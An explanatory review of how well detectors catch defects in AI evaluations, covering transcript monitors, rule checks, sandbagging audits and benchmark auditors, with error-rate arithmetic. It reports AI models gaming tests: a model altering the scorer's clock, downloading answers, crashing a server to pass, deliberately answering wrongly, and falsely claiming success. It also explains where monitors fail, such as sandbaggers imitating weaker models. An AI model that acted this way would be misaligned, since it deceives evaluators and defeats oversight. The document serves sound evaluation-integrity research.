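# Detection probability and false-alarm rate of detectors that check the integrity of AI evaluations

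## What do these detectors look for, and how are their errors counted?

An evaluation-integrity detector flags runs, tasks or results that may not measure what an AI evaluation claims to measure. It can be a rule, a statistical test, a model or a procedure. The simplest detectors search the record of a test for a suspicious command, while the most elaborate are language models that read the whole record and rate how likely it is that something went wrong. Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Its detection probability is the share of real defects that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags by mistake. Psychologists and engineers have long used the same numbers for smoke detectors, cockpit warnings and network intrusion detectors.

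Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, although most benchmarks for AI agents record only whether each attempt passed or failed. A model may pass because it understood a software bug or because it copied the fix from the project's version history.

### The parts of an evaluation

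An AI evaluation is a test in which the evaluator gives an AI system an input and applies a grading rule to its output. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. A model usually attempts each task several times because its output varies. Each attempt is a run (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). The grader, which marks the run, may be a string comparison, a set of software tests, another language model or a person. The transcript is the full record of what the model wrote and did during the run. The evaluator combines the marks into a score, most often the percentage of tasks solved.

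Many current evaluations test agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line or a web browser over many steps. A single transcript can contain thousands of actions, too many for people to read in bulk, so evaluators automate the search for defects. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, call any automated method of finding patterns in transcripts a "scanner". In one example, they suspected that models were refusing parts of a cybersecurity test, which would lower scores, so they searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed clear refusals with different wording that manual reading found. They then built a scanner from a language model.

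### Defects in the behaviour of the tested model

A defect is anything that makes an evaluation result invalid. Some defects lie in what the tested model does. The best documented of these is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the task or grader instead of doing the task. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, describes a case in which a model had to make a piece of code run faster. The model replaced the clock that the scoring program used, so the program measured only a thousandth of the time that had passed.

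Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, lowers the score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would lead to a penalty, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

Whether the model intended to do wrong matters for sandbagging but not for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that subverts the measurement. CAISI's *Background* to that work adds that only the evaluator's intent matters for validity, so a model that misunderstood the rules invalidates the result just as much as one that knowingly broke them. Sandbagging, however, is deliberate by definition, and a model that tried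 properly and failed can produce exactly the same result. METR records an agent that gave up with about half of its token allowance unspent, on a task that people and other models had completed. That looks suspicious, but METR warns that models may act this way for benign reasons.

### Faults of the instrument

The test itself can also be faulty. Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line problems, and Anthropic describes tasks in it that required a script but didn't specify where to save it. The grader looked in one particular place, so an agent could write a perfect script and still fail.

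The answer key may be wrong. In τ-Bench Airline, an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy, and the reference answers for some tasks contradict that policy. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had policy inconsistencies, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding those 25 tasks raised the average rate at which models solved a task in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

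Graders can reject good work or accept bad work. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on this benchmark, then 95% after Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), so the strict grading accounts for only part of the gain. The grader was too lenient in one task on CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a specific software vulnerability. The task counts as solved if the target server stops responding, and CAISI found that GPT-4o had passed by simply sending the server random data until it collapsed.

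Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Cybench, for instance, reuses challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors have posted solutions to many of them online. If a developer's training data included such a solution, the model might recall the answer instead of working it out. CAISI distinguishes this from "solution contamination", in which a model finds the answer during the run. On Cybench, for example, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough and extracted the secret string that the task asked for. Solution contamination is model behaviour and leaves commands in the transcript, whereas contamination of the training data may leave no trace there.

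The server crash on CVE-Bench belongs to both families, since the model took a shortcut and the grader accepted it. A detector that reads transcripts might catch the shortcut, and one that audits tasks might catch the loophole, so a report of error rates has to specify the defect class, a group of defects with a common mechanism. It also has to account for severity, which is how much the defect changes the reported result or a decision based on it.

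### Four outcomes and two rates

Each item a detector checks is either defective or sound. Flagging a defective item is a hit, and failing to flag one is a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm, and leaving one unflagged is a correct rejection. One of METR's monitors, a language model, missed the run with the altered clock, giving it a suspicion score of 0 and praising the "valid algorithmic optimizations". Flagging an honest failure as sandbagging would be a false alarm.

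The two rates follow from these counts, and they match the definitions that Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give for alarm systems in general:

d = hits / (hits + misses)

f = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

Detection probability, d, is also called recall, sensitivity or true positive rate. The false-alarm rate, f, is also called the false positive rate. Because d is calculated only from defective items and f only from sound ones, neither changes just because defects become rarer, as long as the defective items stay as hard to spot and the sound ones as easy to mistake for defective ones.

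Calculating either rate requires knowing the truth about items that the detector did not flag. An evaluator who checks only the flagged items can count hits and false alarms but not misses, so Dubois and colleagues advise also reviewing a sample of unflagged items. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead estimated its cheating monitor's misses by running it on examples of cheating that people had already identified by hand. That estimate depends on the collection of examples, which may lack cases that people also overlook.

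### Moving the threshold

Detectors built from language models usually give a score, and the evaluator chooses how high the score must be to raise a flag. In the system described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, several reviewer models are given a transcript, a rubric, and information about the intended solution. Each gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 that a given kind of cheating occurred, and CAISI reports detections with an average score of 5 or more.

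If the evaluator lowers that threshold to 3, the detector also flags runs with averages from 3 up to 5. Misses fall because some of these runs are defective, but false alarms rise because others are sound. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Each threshold yields one pair (d, f), called its operating point, and the plot of d against f over all thresholds is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen defective item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

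Network security supplies a worked case. In 1998 the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a test of intrusion detectors on simulated traffic from an Air Force base, with 43 intrusion attempts among 660,000 network sessions in one day. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, analysed a ROC curve modelled on one of the tested systems. Three of its operating points, applied to that day's traffic, give these expected counts:

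| False-alarm rate f | Detection probability d | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.60 | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| 0.00005 | 0.66 | 28 | 15 | 33 |
| 0.00015 | 0.72 | 31 | 12 | 99 |

The bottom row has about five more detected intrusions than the top row, but also 86 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

### How many flags are right

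To judge how likely a flag is to be right, a reviewer needs the precision, the share of flags that are right, which Manzey and colleagues call the positive predictive value. Precision depends on d, f and the prevalence π, the share of all items that are defective, so d and f are not enough to determine it.

Take N items. Of these, πN are defective, and the detector flags dπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are sound, and the detector flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and leaves:

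precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an evaluator checks 2,000 runs, 2% of them defective, with a detector that has d = 0.87 and f = 0.05, the rates that METR measured for reward hacking with its best monitor. The detector flags about 35 of the 40 defective runs and 98 of the 1,960 sound ones, so only about 26% of its 133 flags are correct. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the same detector flags about 9 of the 10 defective runs and about 100 sound ones, and its precision drops to about 8%.

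The absence of a flag is much more reliable. At 2% prevalence, about 1,867 runs have no flag, and about five of them (0.3%) are defective. Manzey and colleagues point out that as defects become rarer, a flag is less likely to be correct, while a run without one is more likely to be free of defects.

For rare defects, precision depends much more on f than on d. In the 2% example, increasing d from 0.87 to 1 raises precision only from 26% to 29%, while halving f to 0.025 raises it to about 42%. With the original rates, most flags are correct only where prevalence exceeds f / (d + f), which is about 5.4%.

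Published counts of cheating fall on both sides of that line. The table below applies the formula to several of them, with d = 0.87 and f = 0.05. The AISI figures come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives the shares for each model out of 475 runs.

| What the evaluator counted | Share of runs | Precision at that prevalence |
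|---|---|---|
| Cybench runs solved by finding answers online (CAISI) | 0.3% | 5% |
| CVE-Bench runs solved without the intended vulnerability (CAISI) | 4.8% | 47% |
| Cyber runs with attempted cheating, Claude Mythos Preview (AISI) | 7.8% | 60% |
| Cyber runs with attempted cheating, GPT-5.4 (AISI) | 14.1% | 74% |

The precision column is illustrative, because METR measured its rates on different tasks and CAISI and AISI both describe their counts as lower bounds. Much of the spread arises because CAISI counts only cheating that produced a solution, while AISI counts every attempt. CAISI also saw attempts far more often than successes. In its Cybench analysis, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string, and no guess worked. A failed guess doesn't change the score, so an evaluator who wants a valid score can count the run as sound, but one who studies how models behave would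 not.

Precision measured on a test set needs the same caution. Developers often build test sets with roughly equal numbers of defective and sound examples, because rare defects would otherwise take too long to collect. The detector above has a precision of about 95% on such a set, compared with 26% on the 2,000 runs at the same threshold.

### Two traps in reading published rates

Some fields use "false alarm rate" or "false alarm ratio" to mean the share of alarms that are false (1 − precision) rather than f. In the 2,000-run example, f is 5% but 74% of flags are false, and either number could be called the false alarm rate. The 1998 DARPA test divided false alarms by all network sessions, including intrusions. With only 43 intrusions among 660,000 sessions, the result is almost the same as f. But if half the test set were defective, an f of 10% would be reported as 5%.

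Rates also depend on the unit the evaluator counts. AISI's monitor labels both whole runs and single actions. Suppose a detector has an f of 0.1% per action, meaning it wrongly flags one sound action in a thousand, and its errors are independent. A run of 100 sound actions then receives at least one false flag with probability 1 − 0.999^100, so f per run is about 9.5%. It rises as runs get longer.

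Prevalence also depends on whether we count runs or tasks. On CVE-Bench, unintended solutions made up 4.8% of runs, but several models had found loopholes in at least three of the 15 tasks (20%). If the unit is a finding, such as one entry in a list of suspected errors, f may be meaningless, because nobody can count the cases where the detector was right to report nothing. Only precision can then be measured. Rates per hour also depend on the workload. If the 2,000 runs take a day, 98 false flags come to about four an hour. Running twice as many in parallel raises that to about eight, though f is still 5%.

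## How well do detectors catch cheating and deliberate underperformance?

### How a transcript monitor works

Most published error rates for cheating detectors are for transcript monitors, which are language models that read transcripts. For the monitor that METR tested, a program cuts the transcript into chunks, since a long run can exceed what a model can read at once. It puts the first five messages of the run before every chunk so that the monitor always sees the task description, then inserts each chunk into a fixed prompt. With the prompt for reward hacking, the monitor checks whether the agent is trying to exploit the scoring system or the environment. The prompt includes examples of cheating, such as changing the scoring script or rewriting tests, and of what doesn't count, such as adding extra tests or using a heuristic that the task allows.

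The monitor outputs a written reason and a score from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating). People review the runs whose scores reach the evaluator's threshold. The prompt for sandbagging has the same structure but covers vaguer signs, including giving up with plenty of time left, imitating a weaker model and reasoning about whether the task is a test. It includes an instruction not to flag an agent that is merely bad at the task.

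Most of METR's monitors scored nearly every run either 0 or 10. Moving the threshold from 3 to 7 therefore changes very little, and the evaluator has in effect only one combination of detection rate and false-alarm rate to choose from. GPT-5 spread its scores more than the others. METR also tried asking for several yes-or-no verdicts and using the share of "yes" answers as the score, but this cost much more and worked no better in early tests.

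A rule-based check instead looks up facts in files, logs or the state of the environment, such as whether the grading script still has its original contents or whether the agent opened the file with the answers. Such a check takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same log. However, somebody has to anticipate the exploit and write a condition for it, and the agent must not be able to alter the log.

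### METR's labelled transcripts

In October 2025 METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a set of labelled transcripts for testing monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. A few transcripts have more than one label, so the rows below add up to slightly more than the total.

| Part of MALT | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, unprompted | 103 |
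| Giving up with ample resources left, unprompted | 32 |
| Reasoning about elements of the task, unprompted | 15 |
| Other unprompted behaviour, such as hardcoded solutions | 34 |
| Sandbagging-like behaviour on instruction | 1,505 |
| Benign, checked by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, unchecked | 8,229 |

METR found the natural reward hacks by looking for anomalous scores, searching for keywords and running some automated classification, and a person then reviewed each one. Hacks that these searches missed are not in the set, so a detection probability measured on it may be too high. METR expects about 6% of the labels on unchecked transcripts to be wrong, so it tested its monitors only on the checked ones.

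The sandbagging examples are mostly artificial. METR searched its existing runs for sandbagging and found none, apart from the agents that gave up early, whose motives are unclear. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them on a pretext, solve them only partly, imitate a weaker model or reason about whether to hold back. The model's reasoning often mentioned these instructions, which would have made the sandbagging too easy to detect, so METR had a second model rewrite those passages. For example, "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

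The best monitor, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR's staff can review roughly 5% of runs during an evaluation, and at a 5% false-alarm rate the best detection probabilities were 0.87 for reward hacking and 0.78 for sandbagging. The monitor missed about a fifth of the sandbagging runs, even though the model was acting on an explicit instruction and METR considers many of these examples obvious.

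METR also hid the agent's reasoning trace from the monitor. Detection of reward hacking hardly changed, because an agent has to cheat in its code or commands. However, few of the reward-hacking runs had a visible trace to hide. Detection of sandbagging fell, because some behaviours labelled as sandbagging appear only in the reasoning. Making the reasoning shorter, vaguer or multilingual had little effect on detection of either behaviour.

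Monitors sometimes miss even conspicuous cheating. In the run with the altered clock, o4-mini missed the cheating although the agent's code included a comment about shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer". This monitor was weaker than GPT-5, and its AUROC for reward hacking was somewhere between 0.79 and 0.89. The range is wide because there were few natural hacks.

The sample is also narrow. OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of the natural hacks, and 988 of the 1,014 checked benign runs come from two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The 5% false-alarm rate therefore applies mainly to those two, and might be higher or lower for a model that works differently. METR also left out runs with other kinds of bad behaviour when it measured each rate. With those runs included, performance dropped, especially for reward hacking, because cheating monitors also flagged sandbagging and vice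 versa. Sandbagging flagged as cheating is a false alarm when only cheating is counted, but it still leads the reviewer to a defective run.

METR warns against relying on transcript monitors to catch sandbagging. MALT has no severe, naturally occurring example of it, and real cases could be much subtler than the prompted ones. The monitors are also a year old. Newer models may be better at monitoring, but the agents under test have changed too, so current rates could be higher or lower than the 2025 rates.

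### Separating cheating from honest failure

A monitor can easily clear most of the benign runs it reads. The harder ones are honest failures whose scores are too high for an innocent reason. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes a small test built around this problem. An agent has to reconcile customer orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its submitted list that it marks as complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work.

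A program labels each run by replaying the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and checking before each one whether the agent is about to use one of the two tricks. It then undoes the effects of any trick on the final state and recalculates the score. Suppose an agent finishes three of six orders and removes the other three, for a visible score of 3/3, or 1.0. Restoring the removed orders lowers the score to 3/6, or 0.5. Another agent works on all six orders, makes mistakes in three and marks all six complete. It also scores 1.0, but it used neither trick, so the run counts as an honest failure. These labels describe behaviour and can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

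Kezendirane collected 60 runs from a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, including 14 exploit attempts, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. The monitors were small Llama models and the more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tested with two prompts. One prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score, and the other named the two tricks and asked for a checklist of suspicious events before the verdict. The table gives results for monitors that saw the full log plus a list of what each action had changed. AUROC measures how well a monitor separated exploit attempts from the 29 honest failures whose visible score was too high.

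| Detector | Exploits caught | Honest failures flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, definition by effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Llama 8B, two named tricks | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, definition by effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |
| Gemini, two named tricks | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.84 |
| Two-rule check | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.98 |

Changing the prompt raised the 8B monitor's detection probability from 29% to 93%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate on honest failures from 0% to 57%. AUROC rose only from 0.64 to 0.70, so the new prompt mostly lowered the monitor's threshold for flagging and made it only slightly better at telling exploits from honest failures. With the prompt that named the tricks, giving the monitor the list of changes as extra evidence raised the number of exploits caught from 10 to 13 but doubled the false alarms from 10 to 20.

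Across all prompts and forms of evidence, Gemini caught between 6 and 11 of the 14 exploits and flagged between 1 and 3 of the 35 honest failures. Its AUROC was 0.80, but with so few exploits the 95% interval is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93. The result suggests that using a more capable monitor helps more than further refining a weak monitor's prompt, though it comes from one synthetic task.

The small 8B monitor seems to have flagged ordinary work at a high rate. In a second set of runs, from an even smaller agent, it flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. In almost all of the failures, the visible score was lower than the agent's real progress, which counts against the explanation that the monitor was confusing inflated scores with cheating.

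The two-rule check tests for the same two conditions as the labels, so its perfect detection is close to guaranteed, and Kezendirane treats it as a reference point. The result still supports the conclusion that evaluators don't need a language model to find an exploit they can describe as a condition on the log. Kezendirane also cites BenchShield, a larger system of this type that detects reward hacking with 96% accuracy from records kept by the test infrastructure. But accuracy combines missed detections and false alarms, so if 4% of runs were defective, a detector that never flagged anything would also be 96% accurate.

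### Exploits that nobody has named

Rules catch only the exploits their writers anticipated, so a language model is most useful if it recognises exploits that nobody has described to it. Kezendirane tested this with a third trick, which was not in the rules or any prompt. The agent adds extra orders to its list and completes those. An agent that has finished two of four required orders can raise its score from 2/4 to 4/6 by adding and completing two extra orders.

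Gemini flagged none of five scripted runs with this trick, and none of 25 more in a second round. In the second round, 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders, but it interpreted them as a sign of an incomplete task, even under the prompt that defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

The 8B monitor, given only the log, flagged all 25 of these runs and none of 25 honest runs with the same number of unfinished orders. Every explanation was wrong because it described the agent as removing required orders, when the agent had added others. A reviewer who checked such an explanation against the log would find it false and might dismiss a correct flag. When Kezendirane added the list of changes, the same monitor also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs.

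Training a monitor on known misbehaviour doesn't reliably make it a better detector. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on various subsets of 153,581 examples and tested it on several kinds of misbehaviour. After training on insecure code, the model caught every insecure program in the test with a false-alarm rate of 3%, whereas the original model had missed 59%. But it missed 86% of specification gaming (exploiting loopholes in a task or its scoring) on coding tasks. After training on all the data, it missed 70% of specification gaming that differed from the training examples, compared with 49% for the original model. Training on answers swayed by a hint in the question reduced misses in almost every test, but only because the model flagged 64% to 93% of the benign responses.

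The test set has 3,010 responses, arranged in pairs that answer the same request, with one benign response and one not. The pairing keeps a monitor from succeeding merely because the bad examples involve harder tasks. Yang and colleagues kept a case of specification gaming only if two experts agreed on it, which makes the labels more reliable but removes ambiguous cases, where monitors would probably do worse.

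Across 22 monitor models, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (correlation of −0.54). This is partly because each monitor answered only yes or no, so the model's own tendency to say "yes" acted as the threshold. But some models were worse than others on both rates. Asking monitors to quote evidence reduced misses for open violations of safety rules but sharply increased false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that the request encourages monitors to over-interpret text that is easy to quote.

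Other results that Kezendirane cites suggest that detectors' performance depends heavily on the setting. Gabor and colleagues found frontier models highly effective at judging reward hacking on contest programming problems with clear answers. In a study by Deshpande and colleagues, the best model reached 63% when comparing runs side by side, up from 45% without the comparison. In a study by Martin and Roger, frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Kezendirane's runs lasted at most 30 actions, so they don't test the effect of such long runs.

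### False claims of success

Agents also report finishing tasks that they haven't finished. This isn't cheating in itself, but it can affect the score if a language model grades the run from the transcript, though not if a program checks the final state. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied such claims on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench, and on AppWorld, where agents operate personal apps. On τ²-bench, 616 of 1,730 failed runs ended with the agent falsely claiming success, for example by reporting a refund that wasn't in the database.

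Five language models judged whether a run had succeeded, under several prompts. The best AUROC for separating false from real success was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving the judges the full specification of the correct outcome didn't beat that score. On AppWorld, the task was to separate false claims from admitted failures. The best judge reached 0.54 there, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.37 to 0.27 as it received more context. An AUROC below 0.5 means the judge tends to rank runs in the wrong order.

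Advani attributes this to what the judges took as evidence of completion. On τ²-bench, it was confident closing language, so false successes looked more successful than honest admissions of failure. On AppWorld, where there was no such language, it was long sequences of actions.

Advani got better results with a much simpler detector, a standard classifier trained on word counts (or counts of API calls for AppWorld) from runs whose outcome was known. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld when tested on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani labelled the τ²-bench claims by searching the closing message for phrases such as "successfully". Masking the main trigger words barely changed the result, which suggests that the classifier hadn't simply learned to find them. The AppWorld labels don't depend on the agent's text. The classifier transfers poorly. Moving it between airline and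 retail tasks reduced AUROC to between 0.66 and 0.70, and a new domain would need 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind.

Advani compares the classifier with the best judge when both flag the same share of runs. At a flag rate of 10%, the classifier caught 72% of false successes with a precision of 50%, and the judge caught 13% with a precision of 58%. The precision figures are not comparable because false successes were much more common in the judge's test set. Multiplying the flag rate by the precision gives the share of all runs that were correctly flagged, and dividing that by the share of false successes caught gives the prevalence of false successes. The result is about 7% for the classifier's test set and about 45% for the judge's, which agrees with Advani's description of a judge set with roughly equal numbers of false and real successes.

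The false-alarm rate is f = r(1 − p)/(1 − π). The next table applies this formula to the published figures, with prevalences of 7% and 47.5%.

| Flag rate | Classifier d | Classifier f | Judge d | Judge f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 1.5% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 72% | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| 20% | 89% | 15% | 25% | 17% |

The judge flagged false successes only slightly more often than true ones, so the classifier's advantage is real. Advani's claim that the classifier recovers four to eight times as many cases for the same review effort is less well supported. When nearly half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only about a fifth of the false successes. All five judges also date from 2024 and 2025.

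### Sandbagging without a visible plan

An agent cheats by doing something it shouldn't and sandbags by leaving out something it could have done. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is measured relative to the model's capability, which may be unknown.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, is the most thorough blind test of sandbagging detection. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to perform below their ability unless the input contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A second team, which wasn't told which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to identify them by reading transcripts,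 varying prompts and examining the models' internal activations.

The testers flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models. They were confident that the sandbagger they missed was the only model fit for deployment. Their strongest suspicion about the sandbagger they caught was mistaken, because it concerned a reasoning benchmark on which that model performed normally. They also put a 95% probability on sandbagging by one of the benign models, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with inactive layers that made it look larger. Its weak performance probably looked deliberate because they expected more from a model of that apparent size.

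The missed sandbagger had learned to answer like a weaker model, and its wrong answers closely resembled honest mistakes. If a sandbagging model and an honest weak model produce the same transcripts with the same frequencies, any detector that reads only transcripts will flag both at the same rate, so d equals f at every threshold and AUROC is 0.5.

In a second phase, the testers could train the models on a few correct solutions. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one benign model, but they dropped their suspicion of the other sandbagger, so they classified two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to apply the method to every model and task. In later analysis, training on a single correct demonstration from the same evaluation restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. However, it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so a gain after training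 doesn't prove sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to remove possible sandbagging before an evaluation, since it can correct the score without anyone having to judge the model's motives. They also say they can't estimate detection rates from so few models and a single team of testers. The game was harder than many real cases in one respect, because the sandbaggers were built to deceive the testers and didn't need to write out a plan. But it may have been easier in another, since password-trained models may respond better to retraining than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

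Asking a model whether it sandbags produces many false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrongly answered yes to 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so for 6 of 11. These are per-question rates, but a rule that flags any model with at least one "yes" would have flagged both models.

A statistical test from clinical psychology has a false-alarm rate that evaluators can calculate in advance. Someone who avoids the correct answers on multiple-choice questions will score below the chance level expected of someone who doesn't know them. With 100 questions and four options each, random guessing gives 25 correct answers on average and 16 or fewer about 2% of the time, so flagging scores of 16 or less has an f of about 2% for models that guess at random. The rate would be higher for models with a systematic misconception, which could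 score below chance without deliberately underperforming.

A test for below-chance scores can have a low detection probability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models instructed to underperform tended to favour a particular answer position instead of avoiding the correct answer. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, that strategy scores at chance and the test misses it. The test would also miss a model that could answer 90 questions correctly but deliberately got only 50 right.

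### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Monitors can search the reasoning trace for statements that the model is being tested, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, notes that they miss any awareness the model doesn't put into words. How often models state this awareness varies widely. The paper cites Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

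*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares stated awareness of being evaluated with internal signals in six open-weight models. The signals were measured with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The probe's direction is the average difference in activations between the prompts in 16 short pairs, where one prompt announces a real user and the other an AI evaluator. A new prompt's score is its position along that direction. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Anyone using the probe would have to choose the layer in advance, and some layers did worse than chance.

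The language model GPT-5.4 then checked 3,000 outputs from each model for stated awareness and found none in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. GPT-5.4 was told to choose the lower category when in doubt, so the counts are conservative. The probe and GPT-5.4 also flagged different prompts, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19.

These results don't yield a detection probability or false-alarm rate for awareness, because nobody knows in which runs a model recognised the test. The probe's AUROC measures how well it identifies benchmark prompts, which a model may read without realising what they are. Awareness also doesn't invalidate a result unless it changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their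 behaviour. If that holds generally, a detector that treats every such statement as a defect will flag many sound runs. Even so, according to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said too often that it was being tested.

### What a transcript can reveal

Transcript monitors are best suited to detecting cheating during a run, because the agent has to act on the environment and its actions appear in the log. Rules are better for exploits that evaluators can describe beforehand. A capable monitor can look for the rest, as long as evaluators also test it on exploits its prompt doesn't name. The final state of the environment shows whether a claim of success is false, so comparing the claim with that state is safer than asking a model whether the run looks successful.

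Evaluators can detect sandbagging from a transcript when the model writes down its intention or gives up conspicuously early. When the model makes plausible mistakes and reveals no plan, they need evidence from outside the run, such as its results on related tasks or its performance after training on correct solutions. Unstated evaluation awareness also leaves no reliable trace in the text. To find out whether it affects the model's behaviour, evaluators would have to compare how the model behaves in tests and in ordinary use.

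## How well do detectors find faulty tasks, faulty graders and contaminated data?

A fault in a task exists before any model attempts it and remains until someone repairs it, so an evaluator can audit a benchmark without new runs. The evaluator can also test a suspected fault by giving the grader solutions known to be right or wrong. It is harder to establish whether a task is actually faulty. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, point out that the experts who could judge a task are usually the ones who wrote it, and that the most important faults are those they may have overlooked.

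### How an automated audit works

A task for an agent has four parts that have to agree: the instructions, the environment, a reference solution and the grader. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that puts all four into one prompt. A language model works out what the instructions require, then checks whether the reference solution does that, whether the grader measures it and whether the environment allows it. It merges findings that a single repair would fix and lists the rest with a severity, a confidence score and the supporting lines of code. An expert then judges each finding.

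Experts had reviewed ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, in several rounds before Tu and colleagues audited it. In one task, the instructions named a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read a different file. Another task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched the answer for ordinary drug names such as "Foscarnet". In both tasks, each part looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer has to compare the parts to find the fault.

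Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), a tool by Wang and colleagues, uses agents with a command line. One agent downloads the benchmark and sorts its files into a standard list, and another inspects them and writes findings. In static mode, the auditor sees only the task. In trajectory mode, it also reads transcripts and test output from earlier runs, which can reveal faults such as missing software. On average, static mode found 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode found, so an audit's detection probability depends heavily on the evidence the auditor sees.

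*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds an agent that challenges the auditor's conclusion and runs the reference solution. This helps most with tasks that broke after release because a software package or website changed. Cheap auditor models agreed poorly on which tasks had this fault, with a Cohen's κ between 0.21 and 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But every such fault in this audit also broke the reference solution, so running that solution revealed the problem regardless of what the models concluded. The same check can't expose a grader that is too lenient, because such a grader also accepts the reference solution.

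### How many known defects do audits find?

Measuring detection probability requires a list of defects that the detector had no part in compiling. The lists in the table below differ in how independent they are of the detector. All rows use strict matching, which counts a defect as found only if the audit identified the same underlying fault, not just the right part of the task.

| Detector | Known defects | Found | Origin of the list |
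|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 in ScienceAgentBench | 10 (83%) | BenchGuard's own audit, confirmed by the benchmark's authors |
| ABA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 in ScienceAgentBench | 10 (83%) | The same list |
| BenchGuard, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 in BIXBench | 13 (54%) | Independent expert review |
| ABA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 in BIXBench | 15 (63%) | Independent expert review |
| BenchGuard, five models combined | 24 in BIXBench | 20 (83%) | Independent expert review |
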